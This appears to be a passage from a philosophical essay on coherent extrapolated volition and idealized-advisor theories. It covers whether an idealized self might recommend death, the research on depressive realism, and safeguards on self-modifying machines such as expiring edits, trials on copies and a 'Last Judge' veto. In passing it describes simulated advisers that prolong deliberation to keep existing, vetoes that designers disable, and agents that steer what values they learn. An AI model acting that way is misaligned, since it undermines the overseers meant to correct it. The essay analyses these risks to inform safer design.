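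One reply in the discussion is that the two men may want much the same things. Hardly any mathematician wants to solve a puzzle just to have solved it. He enjoys puzzles, or hopes that publishing the answer will win him respect, which the hunter also hopes to win by becoming chief. On this reading, knowledge has given him new means to an old end. Another reply is that values do depend on circumstances, but that this doesn't make them arbitrary. An extrapolation would then have to specify what a person would want in each set of circumstances, which is harder than giving one answer but not impossible.

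The first reply has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's account of tastes, since an end as vague as respect fits almost any behaviour. One could instead imagine teaching the hunter-gatherer about the Game of Life while leaving him in his tribe. If he is not interested and goes on hunting, knowledge alone has not replaced his ends. The computer scientist's interest would then come from an upbringing in which other people admired such puzzles. Kruel's objection would be weak against the condition that people know more, but serious against the condition that they grow up farther together, because a different upbringing can change someone's ends without correcting any mistake.

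Kruel's other example is an agent who tends to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. After studying game theory, the agent betrays its partner and collects a larger payoff. Kruel asks whether learning helped the agent reach its goal or deleted one of its goals. A commenter answers that the agent is confused. If it cared about its partner, the payoffs should already have included that concern, and no theorem could give it a reason to stop caring. The commenter's logic is right, but a student who spends a term calculating selfish payoffs might still come to care less about other people.

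He also worries that knowledge would spoil some pursuits, since nobody would struggle to discover how intelligence works if a machine already knew and could tell them. One participant replies that under CEV, the better-informed selves say what the present, ignorant self should do, not what they would like to do themselves. This is the advice version again, but it does not fully answer the worry, because the search may feel pointless once an answer is available, even to people who have not looked it up. Other participants suggest that a system that understood this might refuse to answer, or leave some problems for people to solve.

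### Whether any procedure is neutral

For Lonnie and Fred, idealization only has to correct an error. Each man already wants something definite, a settled stomach or a diamond, and lacks a fact about how to get it. But most people have half-formed wishes, and loyalties and principles that conflict, which an idealizing procedure has to turn into a consistent set. Different procedures would do this in different ways, so someone must choose among them, and the whole theory depends on how they justify the choice.

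One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person, such as giving everyone all the facts. But this does not specify the order in which the facts are presented, how vividly they are presented, or how the mind would be changed to hold them all. A human brain could not hold every fact, so the fully informed self might bear little resemblance to a human being. If that self recommended something the original person could not understand, the person could not learn from any further fact whether it had discovered something wonderful or made a mistake.

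Another option is to use whichever procedure the person approves of now. This respects them, but they may never have thought about it, or may approve of a bad procedure for bad reasons. A committed racist might approve of learning from any source except the people he despises. A designer who overrules him needs a standard other than his approval.

A third option is to use the procedure that the idealized self would approve of, as Yudkowsky seems to intend when he asks that people's wishes govern their own extrapolation. But who the idealized self is depends on which procedure is used to idealize him. Suppose open debate would turn a man into a tolerant sceptic who approves of open debate, while fasting and prayer would turn him into a zealot who approves of fasting and prayer. Each idealized self would approve of the procedure that produced him, so their approval can't determine which procedure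 to use.

David Enoch raised a related objection in 2005, which Sobel sets out and answers. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and there would be no reason to repair it. In the same way, Enoch argued, someone has a reason to improve a person's desires first only if they think that desires track an independent good, rather than create the person's good. He made an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value.

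Sobel answers that information matters because desires are about things. A person who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a life with him, and if they are incompatible, her picture of that life is wrong. With better information, her desire would respond to the marriage she would actually have. This does not assume in advance that either choice is better for her. Sobel's reply is a good answer to Enoch, and it justifies giving people accurate information about their options. It does not justify making them cleverer, calmer or more sympathetic, as Yudkowsky's conditions might, or settle how to inform someone who will be changed by the information.

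Nearly all procedures agree about Fred and Lonnie, so the choice of procedure matters little in their cases. No plausible idealization would leave Fred wanting the empty box or recommend milk to Lonnie. The choice matters most when the idealized person is very different from the actual one, because a slight difference in method could then determine whether that person is the sceptic or the zealot. Someone who accepts that no procedure is neutral could still imagine several better-informed versions of themselves and treat each as an adviser, but they would have to use their current values to decide how much to trust each one.

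## Whether the idealized self could be miserable or want to die

If one way of idealizing a man could make him a tolerant sceptic and another a zealot, a third might leave him miserable or with no wish to live. This would be a problem for full-information theories of a person's good, and a worse one for Yudkowsky's proposal, under which a powerful AI would act on what the idealized man wanted.

### Four outcomes

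The worry covers four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | Who exists | Whose life or welfare is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A successor suffers | The successor | The successor's |
| A successor wants its own life to end | The successor | The successor's |
| An idealized self thinks the actual person would be better off dead | Only the actual person | The actual person's |
| A successor's values favour ending other lives | The successor and everyone else | Everyone else's |

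Being miserable, wanting to die, and favoring death for others are separate conditions, and none implies another. A successor in constant pain may still want very much to live, and a successor may also stop caring whether it lives without feeling any pain. An idealized self may be happy and still conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Armstrong's final self wants to destroy all life, but he need not be unhappy.

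When a successor's values favour ending other lives, the potential victims have not consented. Stopping the successor protects other people, so, as Suber notes, it isn't paternalism. Even if the successor were right that its own life was not worth living, it would have no authority over anyone else's.

The idealized self could be miserable, since someone who knew about every act of cruelty in history might find the knowledge unbearable. But the idealized self is hypothetical, so its misery normally hurts nobody. Under the advice version, it says what it wants for the actual person, who will never have that knowledge. Its misery would matter if it distorted the advice, or if the actual person tried to become like it.

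It would also matter if the prediction were detailed enough to have feelings of its own. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post, Yudkowsky insists that the AI's model of a person's possible lives be abstract, so that it does not create people by accident. He admits he has no good way to build a system that judges predicted experiences without having experiences itself. Another commenter quotes a novel by Iain Banks in which most civilizations face the same problem. Once their simulated people can hope and suffer, switching off the simulation amounts to killing them, so scrupulous civilizations either avoid making such people or leave the simulation running indefinitely.

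### The machine that cultivates migraines

Suber's machine, which botched its migraine cure and now cannot stop giving itself migraines, is a simple example of a successor that suffers. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, it is moved by a desire it does not want to be moved by, and it has not come to value pain. Its terminal values may be unchanged, in which case it has lost control of itself without any value drift. Unlike the contented vampires, it does not approve of what it has become, so someone who fixed its code would probably be doing what it wanted.

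The machine may be unable to repair itself, however, if the edit also damaged the abilities it needs to do so. Suber mentions other edits that make a machine more susceptible to pain, leave it cold and numb, or cloud all its experiences with depression. Depression could be harder to detect than migraines, because a machine that was always gloomy would have no good hours to compare with the bad ones. It might take the gloom for an accurate view of its prospects and decide that it did not want to live.

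The migraine case shows that self-modification can produce misery, but it is no evidence that idealization can. The machine suffers because it knew too little about its own code, and a better-informed version of it would have advised against the edit.

### Sobel's objection

Sobel argued in 1994 that knowing far more than any actual person could distort an idealized self's judgement. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author explain the objection in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, where "personal CEV" means the extrapolated volition of a single individual. If an accident caused us severe mental damage, we might be unable to judge our lives objectively, because they would be so much harder than before. An idealized self, accustomed to perfection, might see ordinary life the same way and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

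Sobel worries that the idealized self may judge ordinary life by how far it falls short of the idealized self's own life, rather than by how good or bad ordinary life is. Muehlhauser and his co-author stress that Sobel does not deny that death can sometimes be good for someone.

Suppose that, on a fixed scale, the idealized self's life is worth 1,000, the actual person's life 60 and death 0. The actual person can't have the idealized life, so the relevant comparison is between 60 and 0, and living is better. If the idealized self, as adviser, instead compares the actual life with its own, which is worth 940 more, it may mistake a life worth 60 for one worth −20 and recommend death.

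One weakness of the comparison with brain damage is that a person with a brain injury loses abilities she had and plans that depended on them, whereas an ordinary person never had perfect knowledge to lose. If the injury is so bad mainly because of the loss, an idealized self has no reason to regard ordinary life as a similar disaster.

In a related dispute about actual people, some theorists argue from the past desires of certain dementia patients that it is in those patients' best interests to die. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, rejects three versions of this argument. In the one she finds most interesting, a person's good depends partly on the shape of their life as a whole. Her conclusion makes Sobel's idealized self look less authoritative, because the patient once had the desires in question, while the actual person never had the idealized self's desires. But a defender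 of idealization could reply that the patient's past desires may have been ill informed, so rejecting them does not settle how much weight better-informed desires should have.

Sobel also doubts the adviser because the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Suspense, for example, requires not knowing the ending, and much of the pleasure of solving a problem comes from not having the answer. An adviser who has outgrown such pleasures may know that people enjoy them but no longer see why anyone would live for them.

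### Ways to answer Sobel

In the same comment, Yudkowsky traces Sobel's objection to a quirk of human judgement. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and they measure both from their current position. On this account, an idealized self that kept the quirk would feel the drop from 1,000 to 60 as a loss of about 1,900 to 2,350. Experimenters can exploit these judgements to lead people into circular preferences, so an extrapolation that aims at consistent values has to replace them anyway. The resulting self would rank outcomes directly. It would also understand the actual person accurately and know that a modest improvement would make that person very happy.

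This is a good answer if the bias comes only from measuring against the wrong position. It does not help if the idealized self has stopped valuing what ordinary lives contain, because a consistent ranking can still put death above an ordinary life. Yudkowsky's remarks on heroin suggest a way to deal with that problem. He predicts that as a heroin addict he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want this to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge possible future experiences by his current values than count each future self's desires in proportion to their strength. By the same reasoning, if he would stop wanting to live after some long process of change, that would not by itself be a reason for him to die.

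Another commenter thinks the obvious advice would be to raise the actual person to the idealized self's level, and argues that this must always be possible because someone has already created the idealized self. But predicting what a changed person would want is easier than changing them, just as an engineer can calculate how a bridge would bear a load without building it. The actual person might also prefer their own limited life to a perfect one that seemed to belong to somebody else.

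A third commenter proposes fixing the standard of judgement before the extrapolation begins. A person might choose a weighted average of longevity, happiness, procreation and influence on the world, score each simulated life by it, and pick an acceptable life from the top ten. This would prevent later experience from changing the standard. But a reply points out that someone who already had a satisfactory standard would not need an idealized self. Giving longevity a large weight also makes the procedure unlikely to recommend death, whatever the facts are.

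Several readers object that Sobel treats the idealized self too much like a human being, who could become bored, contemptuous or insane. A very different mind might have none of these weaknesses. Defenders of idealization therefore face a difficult choice, because a humanlike adviser may have human biases, but the actual person needs some other reason to care what a very different adviser thinks.

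Muehlhauser and his co-author respond that personal CEV does not have to be perfect. An ideal adviser theory defines a person's good, so a single wrong verdict would refute it, whereas an AI would use personal CEV only to estimate, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone. This answers many odd counterexamples, but it is less reassuring here because nobody can reverse a death caused by a wrong verdict.

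They also consider a parliament, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. The AI can then combine conflicting advice, and no single adviser has to live every life. But they concede that the parliament does not clearly answer the claim that an idealized self would think the actual person better off dead.

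Voting corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. If each of 101 members independently had a 30 per cent chance of being biased against ordinary life, the chance of a biased majority would be less than 1 in 10,000. But if idealization itself caused the bias, all 101 might share it. Muehlhauser and his co-author add that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". A commenter worries that even sane members might be selfish. They might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or decide that the actual person was not really them and choose whatever life was most amusing to watch.

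### The general argument

The danger does not depend on Sobel's comparison with brain damage. A more general argument has four premises:

1. Extrapolation adds truths and arguments to what a person knows.
2. Some of these may weaken the person's attachment to life.
3. Nothing guarantees that later steps will restore the attachment.
4. The framework acts on what the person would want at the end.

If all four premises hold, the framework could result in a person being killed, or left to die, when they currently want to live. The argument shows that this is possible, not that it is likely. It also depends on an unstated premise that the idealized self wants for the actual person what it wants for itself. An idealized self might want to die because it has learned everything and has nothing left to do, but still want the actual person, who has plenty left to learn, to live for many years.

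Extrapolation adds truths by definition, but those truths can be of very different kinds. Telling Fred which box contains the diamond gives him no reason to care less about being alive. Yudkowsky's other conditions change the person as well as their information. In general, the more an extrapolation changes besides beliefs, the more ways it can affect someone's attachment to life.

Learning new truths could weaken a person's attachment to life if it depends on a false belief. Suppose a man endures a hard life only because he expects to be reunited with his brother, not knowing that his brother has died. If he learned this, he would lose his reason for going on, at least until he found another. But false beliefs can also make people want to die. Someone may wrongly believe that everyone would be better off without her, or that she will never feel differently. Learning the truth would strengthen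 her attachment to life. Nobody knows which effect would be more common among fully informed people.

### Whether low mood goes with accuracy

Many people believe that depressed people see the world more accurately than others do. If true, this might seem to support the claim that more truth would weaken people's attachment to life. The belief grew out of four experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over it. Control meant the difference between how often the light came on when they pressed the button and when they didn't. If it came on 75 per cent of the time either way, they had no control.

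*Moderately More Than You Wanted To Know*, a forum review of the evidence, reports a sample of 288 undergraduates, half of whom had reported symptoms of depression on a questionnaire. The depressed students were fairly accurate about their lack of control. The others tended to overestimate their control, especially when the light came on often or they wanted it to come on. Psychologists use the term "depressive realism" for the supposed accuracy of depressed people.

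Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the idea again in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. According to SciTechDaily's description of the task, participants chose in each of 40 rounds whether to press a button, then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. Two groups had no control over the light, which appeared a quarter of the time for one group and three-quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control and saw the light three-quarters of the time after pressing.

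People with more depressive symptoms did not judge their control more accurately in either sample. Online participants with more symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, although the researchers thought anxiety might explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Participants also estimated their scores on an intelligence test, and depression had no effect on their overconfidence.

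Alloy does not accept the study as a refutation. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* (2022), she objects that Dev and colleagues recreated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust results. She also objects that they asked about control throughout the task and screened participants for depression in advance rather than on the day. Their non-depressed participants did not show the usual illusion of control, which she thinks makes any comparison hard to interpret. But Alloy also says that the claim that depressed people perceive the world more accurately is too broad, and that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who coordinated a large project to replicate psychological findings, called the new study solid but added that no replication is definitive.

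An earlier analysis, Moore and Fresco (2012), also found a small effect. Across 75 studies with 7,305 participants, depressed and non-depressed people differed by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen non-depressed person would be more positively biased than a randomly chosen depressed person about 52 per cent of the time. In studies that could compare people's judgements with an objective standard, the difference fell to 0.03. Depressed people were also too positive on average, but less so than others.

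Studies of clinical patients are also mixed. In a 1995 experiment with 45 women, a third of them depressed and a third formerly depressed, the researchers reported only limited support for depressive realism. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found no effect, even when the experimenters encouraged depressed participants to ruminate. The depressed participants and the comparison group both had an illusion of control. But *Illusions of causality* says researchers have replicated the effect under many conditions.

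That paper suggests that where the depressive realism effect does occur, passivity may help to explain it. Suppose a light comes on in 75 per cent of rounds, whether or not anyone presses a button. Someone who presses it in all 40 rounds sees about 30 lights and never finds out what happens without a press. Someone who presses it in only 20 sees about 15 lights in those rounds and 15 in the others, and can tell that pressing makes no difference. The second person has better evidence because they pressed less often, not necessarily because they think more clearly. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* examines the same explanation.

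In some versions of the task, the non-depressed participants may not have been wrong. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments in which the original effect appeared only when the pauses between rounds were long and the light came on often. During a pause nobody can press the button, and the light stays off. Suppose a participant presses in 20 of 40 rounds, and the light comes on in 15 of the 20 rounds with a press and 15 of the 20 without. If each of 40 pauses also counts as an occasion without a press, the light came on in 15 of 60 such occasions, or 25 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of the rounds with a press. On that count, a participant who reports some control is reporting a real difference of 50 percentage points.

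Depression did not help people predict events outside their control either. In a study of the 2010 football World Cup, depressed forecasters were less accurate than others, mainly because they paid too little attention to how often each kind of result normally occurs.

We can infer very little about idealized minds from this research. Most participants had mild symptoms at worst, and they were judging their control over a light, not whether their lives were worth living. The results are also correlations, and even a strong correlation might exist because depression makes people more accurate, rather than because accuracy makes them depressed. Telling a cheerful student that the button does nothing would probably not lower her mood for long. The evidence undermines a popular reason for expecting better-informed people to despair, but it does not show that a vastly better-informed person would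 be happy or want to live.

### People who consider suicide

People who consider suicide in real life are not idealized selves, and the arguments about idealized selves are no guide to what they should do. Many are depressed, in severe pain or in a crisis, and depression can make a person certain that nothing will improve even when treatment would help. According to Jordan News, clinicians have turned to cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps depressed patients identify distortions in their thinking. Allen Miller, a psychologist at the Beck Institute, thinks therapists would do patients a disservice by accepting what they say as reality without gently asking them to examine it.

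A depressed person's feeling that they finally see clearly is therefore poor evidence that they do. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and depression is treatable. Anyone who has such thoughts should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust, and should call emergency services if they are in immediate danger.

### Whether attachment would return

Nothing guarantees that later steps of an extrapolation would restore a lost attachment to life, but the danger depends heavily on how likely they are to do so. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the attachment. If it never comes back, the chance that it has gone after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If every later step has a 4 per cent chance of restoring it, the chance that it is missing settles at 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, however long the process continues.

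A person who dies cannot later change their mind, but an AI predicting what their idealized self would want can continue past the point at which that self would want to die and calculate what it would think after another ten years of reflection. If the AI stopped the first time the predicted self wanted to die, it would treat a possibly temporary state as the person's final opinion. But if it continued only until the wish to live returned, it would be choosing its stopping point to get a particular answer.

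Someone could also ask for their attachment to life to be kept in the extrapolation, since Yudkowsky would give people a say in which of their desires it includes. If a woman loves her life and wants to go on loving it, that second-order desire counts in favour of keeping the attachment. This would protect her as long as her extrapolated versions still had that desire. If they lost it along with the attachment, the protection would depend on whether the AI consulted her as she is now.

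### Which versions escape

A full-information theory does not by itself make anything happen. An adult could learn that her idealized self would want her dead, find this unconvincing, and ignore it. Rosati (1995) notes that not everything an informed person might want herself to want is part of her good. For example, an idealized self might want the actual person to sacrifice her life to save strangers, which could be admirable without being good for her.

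The versions of extrapolation differ in how well they avoid the conclusion:

| Version | Does it escape? |
|---|---|
| It corrects beliefs and keeps terminal values fixed | Yes, if the person values life for its own sake and no other value outweighs it |
| It accepts only results that the actual person would readily agree to | Yes, if the person wants to live |
| It acts only on wishes that most extrapolated people share | Yes, unless extrapolation weakens most people's attachment to life |
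| It describes a person's good and leaves the decision to them | Yes, although the description may be wrong |
| It changes the person without limit and acts on the result | No |

Requiring the actual person's agreement does not protect someone who already wants to die. If despair has distorted her thinking, she might agree to a verdict that she would reject after treatment. She needs an extrapolation that goes further from her present opinions, but people who love life are safer with one that stays close to their own, so no single limit on that distance suits both.

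Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly all extrapolated people might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. If 1 in 100 of them wanted to die because of something peculiar to their own development, an AI that needed general agreement would not act on their wish. But if acquiring vast knowledge weakened nearly everyone's attachment to life, the extrapolated people might well agree on wanting to die. Their agreement would then be evidence about the effects of the process, as Armstrong feared.

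Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard for bringing something about than for preventing it. This gives further protection, because killing people would be bringing something about. The rule helps less when the AI is about to save someone. Suppose it plans to cure a fatal disease and the extrapolated selves object. Their objection could count as a warning against interfering, which would need less support, even though heeding it would let people die. The protection therefore depends on whether the AI classes withholding a cure as preventing an intervention or as causing deaths.

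### Mistake or discovery

The conclusion that someone is better off dead does not by itself prove that the procedure that reached it is faulty, because informed and competent people sometimes choose a shorter life. Suber describes an 85-year-old with cancer who declines chemotherapy, preferring a shorter life with palliative care to a longer one on painful and nauseating drugs. He thinks most people would support this decision. He also thinks we might let a machine risk destroying itself to escape crippling pain. An idealized self could reach a similar conclusion for similar reasons.

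If the idealized self wants to die, that doesn't prove it has discovered something about the actual person's good. Loeb's two intuitions about a person's good conflict here, because a self that knows more but no longer cares about anything in the actual person's life may be unable to motivate that person.

The reasons behind the verdict help distinguish a mistake from a discovery. If the idealized self points to a fact about the actual person's future, such as an illness that will cause untreatable pain, the person can check the fact and decide how much it matters to them. If its only reason is that its own life is much better, it has made the mistake Sobel described. If it has simply stopped caring, without learning anything that explains the change, the process may have damaged its ability to value things. The hardest case is an argument the actual person can't follow, because neither they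 nor anyone advising them could tell an insight from a fault in the process.

The procedure's error rate also matters. Suppose a flawless adviser would conclude in 1 case in 1,000 that the person was better off dead. Suppose also that the actual procedure always identifies these cases but wrongly gives the same verdict in 1 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 people, it would give 100 correct verdicts in favour of death and 999 mistaken ones, so such a verdict would be right only about 9 per cent of the time. A veto on all such verdicts would block both the 999 mistaken ones and the 100 correct ones.

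## Safeguards on self-modification and what they cost

Other safeguards involve the same trade-off as vetoing verdicts in favour of death. A rule that stops an agent from acquiring bad values usually also stops it from acquiring some better ones. How much the agent loses depends on what the safeguard checks and who does the checking.

### Changes that expire

A machine that can edit its own code can give an edit a time limit. Suber suggests this to make experiments safer, since a harmful change would expire by itself. If the botched migraine cure had lasted only a week, the machine would have recovered even though it could no longer repair itself.

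Many computers return to the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one, because a user who can't see the screen can't click a button to undo the change. Automatic reversion protects someone whom the change has disabled, but not someone who has come to like it. If the pill that makes Gandhi want to murder people wore off after a week unless he renewed it, he would renew it.

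The old settings therefore have to return regardless of what the modified self wants. The restored self can then review the records of the trial and decide whether to make the change permanent. If a vampire's bite wore off after a month, Paul's hesitant human could remember life as a vampire and judge it by her human preferences. But it is unclear how much she would learn from remembering that she enjoyed blood if the thought now disgusted her.

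When a temporary edit expires, any harm it caused to others remains. Suber suggests that a machine might experiment only when it has no important work to do or cannot hurt anyone, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the Sirens. A month's trial also misses effects that take a year to appear. And a machine that can rewrite all its code can remove the time limit, so someone else may have to enforce it.

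Short trials also discourage changes that take time to become worthwhile. Someone who gave up the violin after a month would remember only what it is like to play badly.

### Restoring a contented successor

A backup allows others to restore a machine after an edit goes wrong. Suber thinks restoring it is clearly permissible, and compassionate, if the machine agreed beforehand and defined a botched edit precisely enough. He compares such instructions to a living will. An instruction like "Restore me if I cannot stop giving myself migraines" leaves the machine's friends little to decide. But if the instruction is "Restore me if I become a worse person", they have to apply their own idea of what is worse, so the restoration would carry out their will more than the machine's.

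Without instructions, whether restoring the successor is justified depends on whether it is competent. If the edit left it unable to make decisions, others might restore it so that it can make them again. If it is competent and pleased with its new state, Suber regards restoring it as coercion. He thinks the coercion is even stronger if others restore a competent machine because they think it has harmed itself, since they would be replacing its judgement of its own welfare with theirs.

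The hardest case is a machine that leaves clear instructions and later rejects them. Suppose it asks its friends to restore it if it ever loses interest in music, then loses interest, remains competent, and tells them to leave it alone. In a footnote, Suber asks whether following a living will against the machine's present wishes is paternalism it has consented to, or not paternalism at all. His version of the question is easier because he describes the present will as "perhaps incompetent".

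If the successor is competent, enforcing the instructions gives its earlier self a veto that Suber generally refuses to give. He could let a competent successor cancel the instructions, just as a competent patient can change a living will. But then they would not protect the machine from becoming a clear-headed successor that is happy with values the machine now rejects. The Russian nobleman's wife faces the same choice when her husband asks her to revoke his document.

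Restoration also does more harm the longer the successor has lived. After ten years, the successor may have friends and projects of its own, and the restored machine would remember none of them. If the successor is a person, erasing it after so long looks like killing one person to bring back another. The instructions could lapse after a year to limit this harm, but then they would not protect against drift that takes longer than that.

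### Trials on a copy

A machine could try an edit on a copy of itself instead of editing itself directly. Suber calls the original Hal 1.0 and the edited copy Hal 1.1. After the trial, Hal 1.0 can decide, without anyone else intervening, to erase the copy, erase itself because it thinks the copy is better, keep both, or erase the copy and install the edit in itself.

If Hal 1.1 develops incurable migraines, Hal 1.0 has avoided them. But these machines are persons by assumption, so the trial has made another person suffer, and erasing that person afterwards looks like murder. Hal 1.0 could point out that it agreed to the experiment before making the copy, and that both versions remember agreeing. This justifies the risk of pain fairly well, but it justifies the killing less well, because Hal 1.1 may now want very much to live.

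The two versions may each want to erase the other. Suber says each is then trying to force "Hal" to be a version of itself that it would rather not be. He compares this to people restricting their future selves, for example by committing themselves to a mental institution or pouring away all the alcohol in the house. He thinks the question of murder has to be settled first, and does not decide between the two.

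Neither version has an obviously stronger claim. Hal 1.0 existed first, but that does not make its values better, and Hal 1.1 may be the improvement that Hal 1.0 set out to make. The trial protects against drift only if Hal 1.0 keeps control of the outcome. Hal 1.0 will then reject a violent copy, but it may also reject a wiser one because it cannot recognize the improvement.

A machine could instead keep copies from many stages of its development and let them vote on each new edit. But a machine whose values had drifted could create its own voters. If five copies had the old values and a majority decided, the machine could make six harmless edits, save a copy after each, and win every later vote. Giving each copy a veto would prevent this, but the oldest copy could then block every change. That copy would also have to keep existing in a world it no longer understood, just to serve as a guard.

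### The Last Judge

Someone who approves edits one at a time can miss where the series is heading. Yudkowsky discusses a check on the final result. Before irrevocably setting a powerful AI in motion, the programmers would show the predicted outcome to a "Last Judge", someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would approve or reject it. A judge who still had the original Gandhi's values would see that the pills lead to murders in Delhi and would refuse the first one.

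Yudkowsky doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have questioned ending slavery if it led to this. He expects moral standards to improve, so every good future will contain something that would horrify people today, and a judge who rejects whatever is horrifying would reject them all.

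The judge can stop the process but cannot choose its result. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a refusal, the programmers may try a different method of extrapolation, but he would allow them about three attempts, because more attempts would give them more influence over the future. If one bit of influence is a choice between two results, choosing freely among three would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, and choosing among sixteen would give them four.

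Repeated attempts also make the judge's approval less informative. If every result is bad but the judge has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for good, the chance that it approves at least one is 14 per cent after three attempts (1 − 0.95³) and 56 per cent after sixteen.

Yudkowsky reaches these limits by asking what he would advise religious terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would not want them to keep changing the method until everyone in the predicted future shared their faith, so he thinks he should not keep changing it until the predicted future suits him.

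*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a forum post, describes how a veto could fail even if its designers built it as planned. In the version it criticizes, the judge with the veto is an extrapolated person. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. The resulting mind knows it does not derive from a human being, and it is so uneasy about overruling humans that it approves an AI that will hurt Steve. The actual Steve doesn't object because he has never understood the flaw in the plan.

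The forum post also warns that even if the veto works, the designers may decide that a judge that keeps refusing is faulty and disable it, especially if they fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. The veto could also make them careless, like a driver who thinks a seat belt prevents every injury. The post does not argue against having a judge, only against relying on one.

### How strict a veto should be

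Suppose a judge can see only how far a proposed change would move someone's values, on a scale from 0 to 100. Worthwhile changes are spread evenly between 0 and 80, and cases of drift between 20 and 100. The judge blocks every change above a fixed limit:

| Largest change allowed | Worthwhile changes blocked | Drift let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 per cent | None |
| 50 | 37.5 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
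| 80 | None | 75 per cent |

A strict veto preserves most of the original self's errors, but one lenient enough to let the self correct them also lets most of the drift through. A strict limit makes sense for changes nobody can reverse, since people can usually reconsider an improvement they rejected. But a veto that delayed the end of slavery by fifty years would have been disastrous for the people enslaved in that time, even if the judge eventually relented.

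The judge can make fewer mistakes of both kinds only by learning something else about the change, such as the reasons for it. A commenter on Armstrong's series of increasingly altruistic selves proposed drawing out those reasons through a simulated argument between the first self and the last. The first self could then accept only part of the series. If the fourth self can convince him and the seventh cannot, the extrapolation stops at the last point he finds convincing.

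One participant in the discussion considers guarding against manipulation by a cleverer final self by limiting that self's arguments to written if-then statements with probabilities attached. For example, the final self might write that if mosquitoes feel pain, there is a 90 per cent chance that the original self would want to protect them. This rules out tears and hypnotic voices, but he is not sure that it rules out brainwashing, or that it would persuade many racists.

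People often lose a prejudice by living or working with people they despised, and a list of conditional statements can't replace that experience. Restricting the argument further would therefore protect the first self from manipulation but also block some good influences. The two selves may also disagree about what counts as a good argument. If the first treats scripture as evidence and the last doesn't, the first will probably remain unconvinced, whoever is right.

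### Limits set in advance

Another proposal in the discussion limits the extrapolation to two or three steps from the person's present values. A limit of two would let Armstrong 1 become Armstrong 3, and a limit of three would let him become Armstrong 4, but neither would let him become Armstrong 7, who wants to destroy all life.

Limiting the number of steps is not enough, because a single pill that removed all of Gandhi's reluctance to kill would count as one step. A rule that also limited each step to 5 points would cap the total change over three steps at 15 points. But it would also prevent the changes in values that most people go through as they grow up, unless childhood counted as very few steps.

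The proposal lets the extrapolated self raise or lower the limit later, which could undo the protection. If the self reached after three steps can allow three more, and later selves do the same, ten extensions allow 33 steps in total, more than enough to take a Gandhi from 100 to 0. If only the original self can raise the limit, the limit holds, but he must again judge values he may not understand.

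A fixed stopping point, such as a binding promise to take only five of the graded pills, has no such loophole if someone else enforces it. It allows a little change, stops a series of approved steps, and requires no judgement at the time. But people have to choose the stopping point before they learn anything from the steps. A woman who binds herself at twenty never to give away more than a tenth of her income can't give more at forty, even if she has since learned how much good it would do.

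A guardian could be more flexible, because it can take account of circumstances nobody foresaw. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, people can sign a contract that lets someone use force to keep them from addictions and other harmful changes to their minds. Yudkowsky, discussing the novel, asks what entitles a past self to coerce a future one, and whether such a contract could let a church reconvert someone who had lost their faith. A law that forbade contracts like that would already distinguish good states of mind from bad ones, so it could forbid the bad ones directly.

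One reply is that people's rationality varies, so at some point they will almost certainly think less clearly than they do today. This is a good reason to let a guardian stop a sudden lapse, but not to let one reverse a change of values that a person settled on after years of reflection, because the later self may think more clearly than the earlier one.

### Adjusting principles as well as desires

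All these safeguards check a change after someone has proposed it. Another approach is to change how a mind resolves conflicts between its principles and desires. A person who rewrites every desire to fit their principles can do great damage if one principle is bad. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's series suggests adjusting both principles and desires until they are consistent, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium.

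Suppose a man believes he should care equally about everyone, but he cares more about five people close to him than about strangers. If bringing each attachment into line with the principle takes 10 points of change, revising all five takes 50. Amending the principle to permit special ties might take only 10. A method that minimizes total change would then amend the principle and leave his attachments as they are.

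The same arithmetic can protect prejudice. Suppose a man accepts that all people are equal but despises five groups of them. Giving up his belief in equality takes 10 points of change, and giving up the five prejudices takes 50. The method would discard the belief in equality, the better part of his values, because it is one belief against five prejudices. The method could give more weight to principles, or less to feelings that depend on false beliefs, but the choice of weights would determine much of the result.

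### Agents that steer what they learn

Designers who do not trust themselves to write down good values could build an agent that learns its values from people. The agent's values can then grow and be corrected, but it already has some values while it learns, and may use them to decide what to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection.

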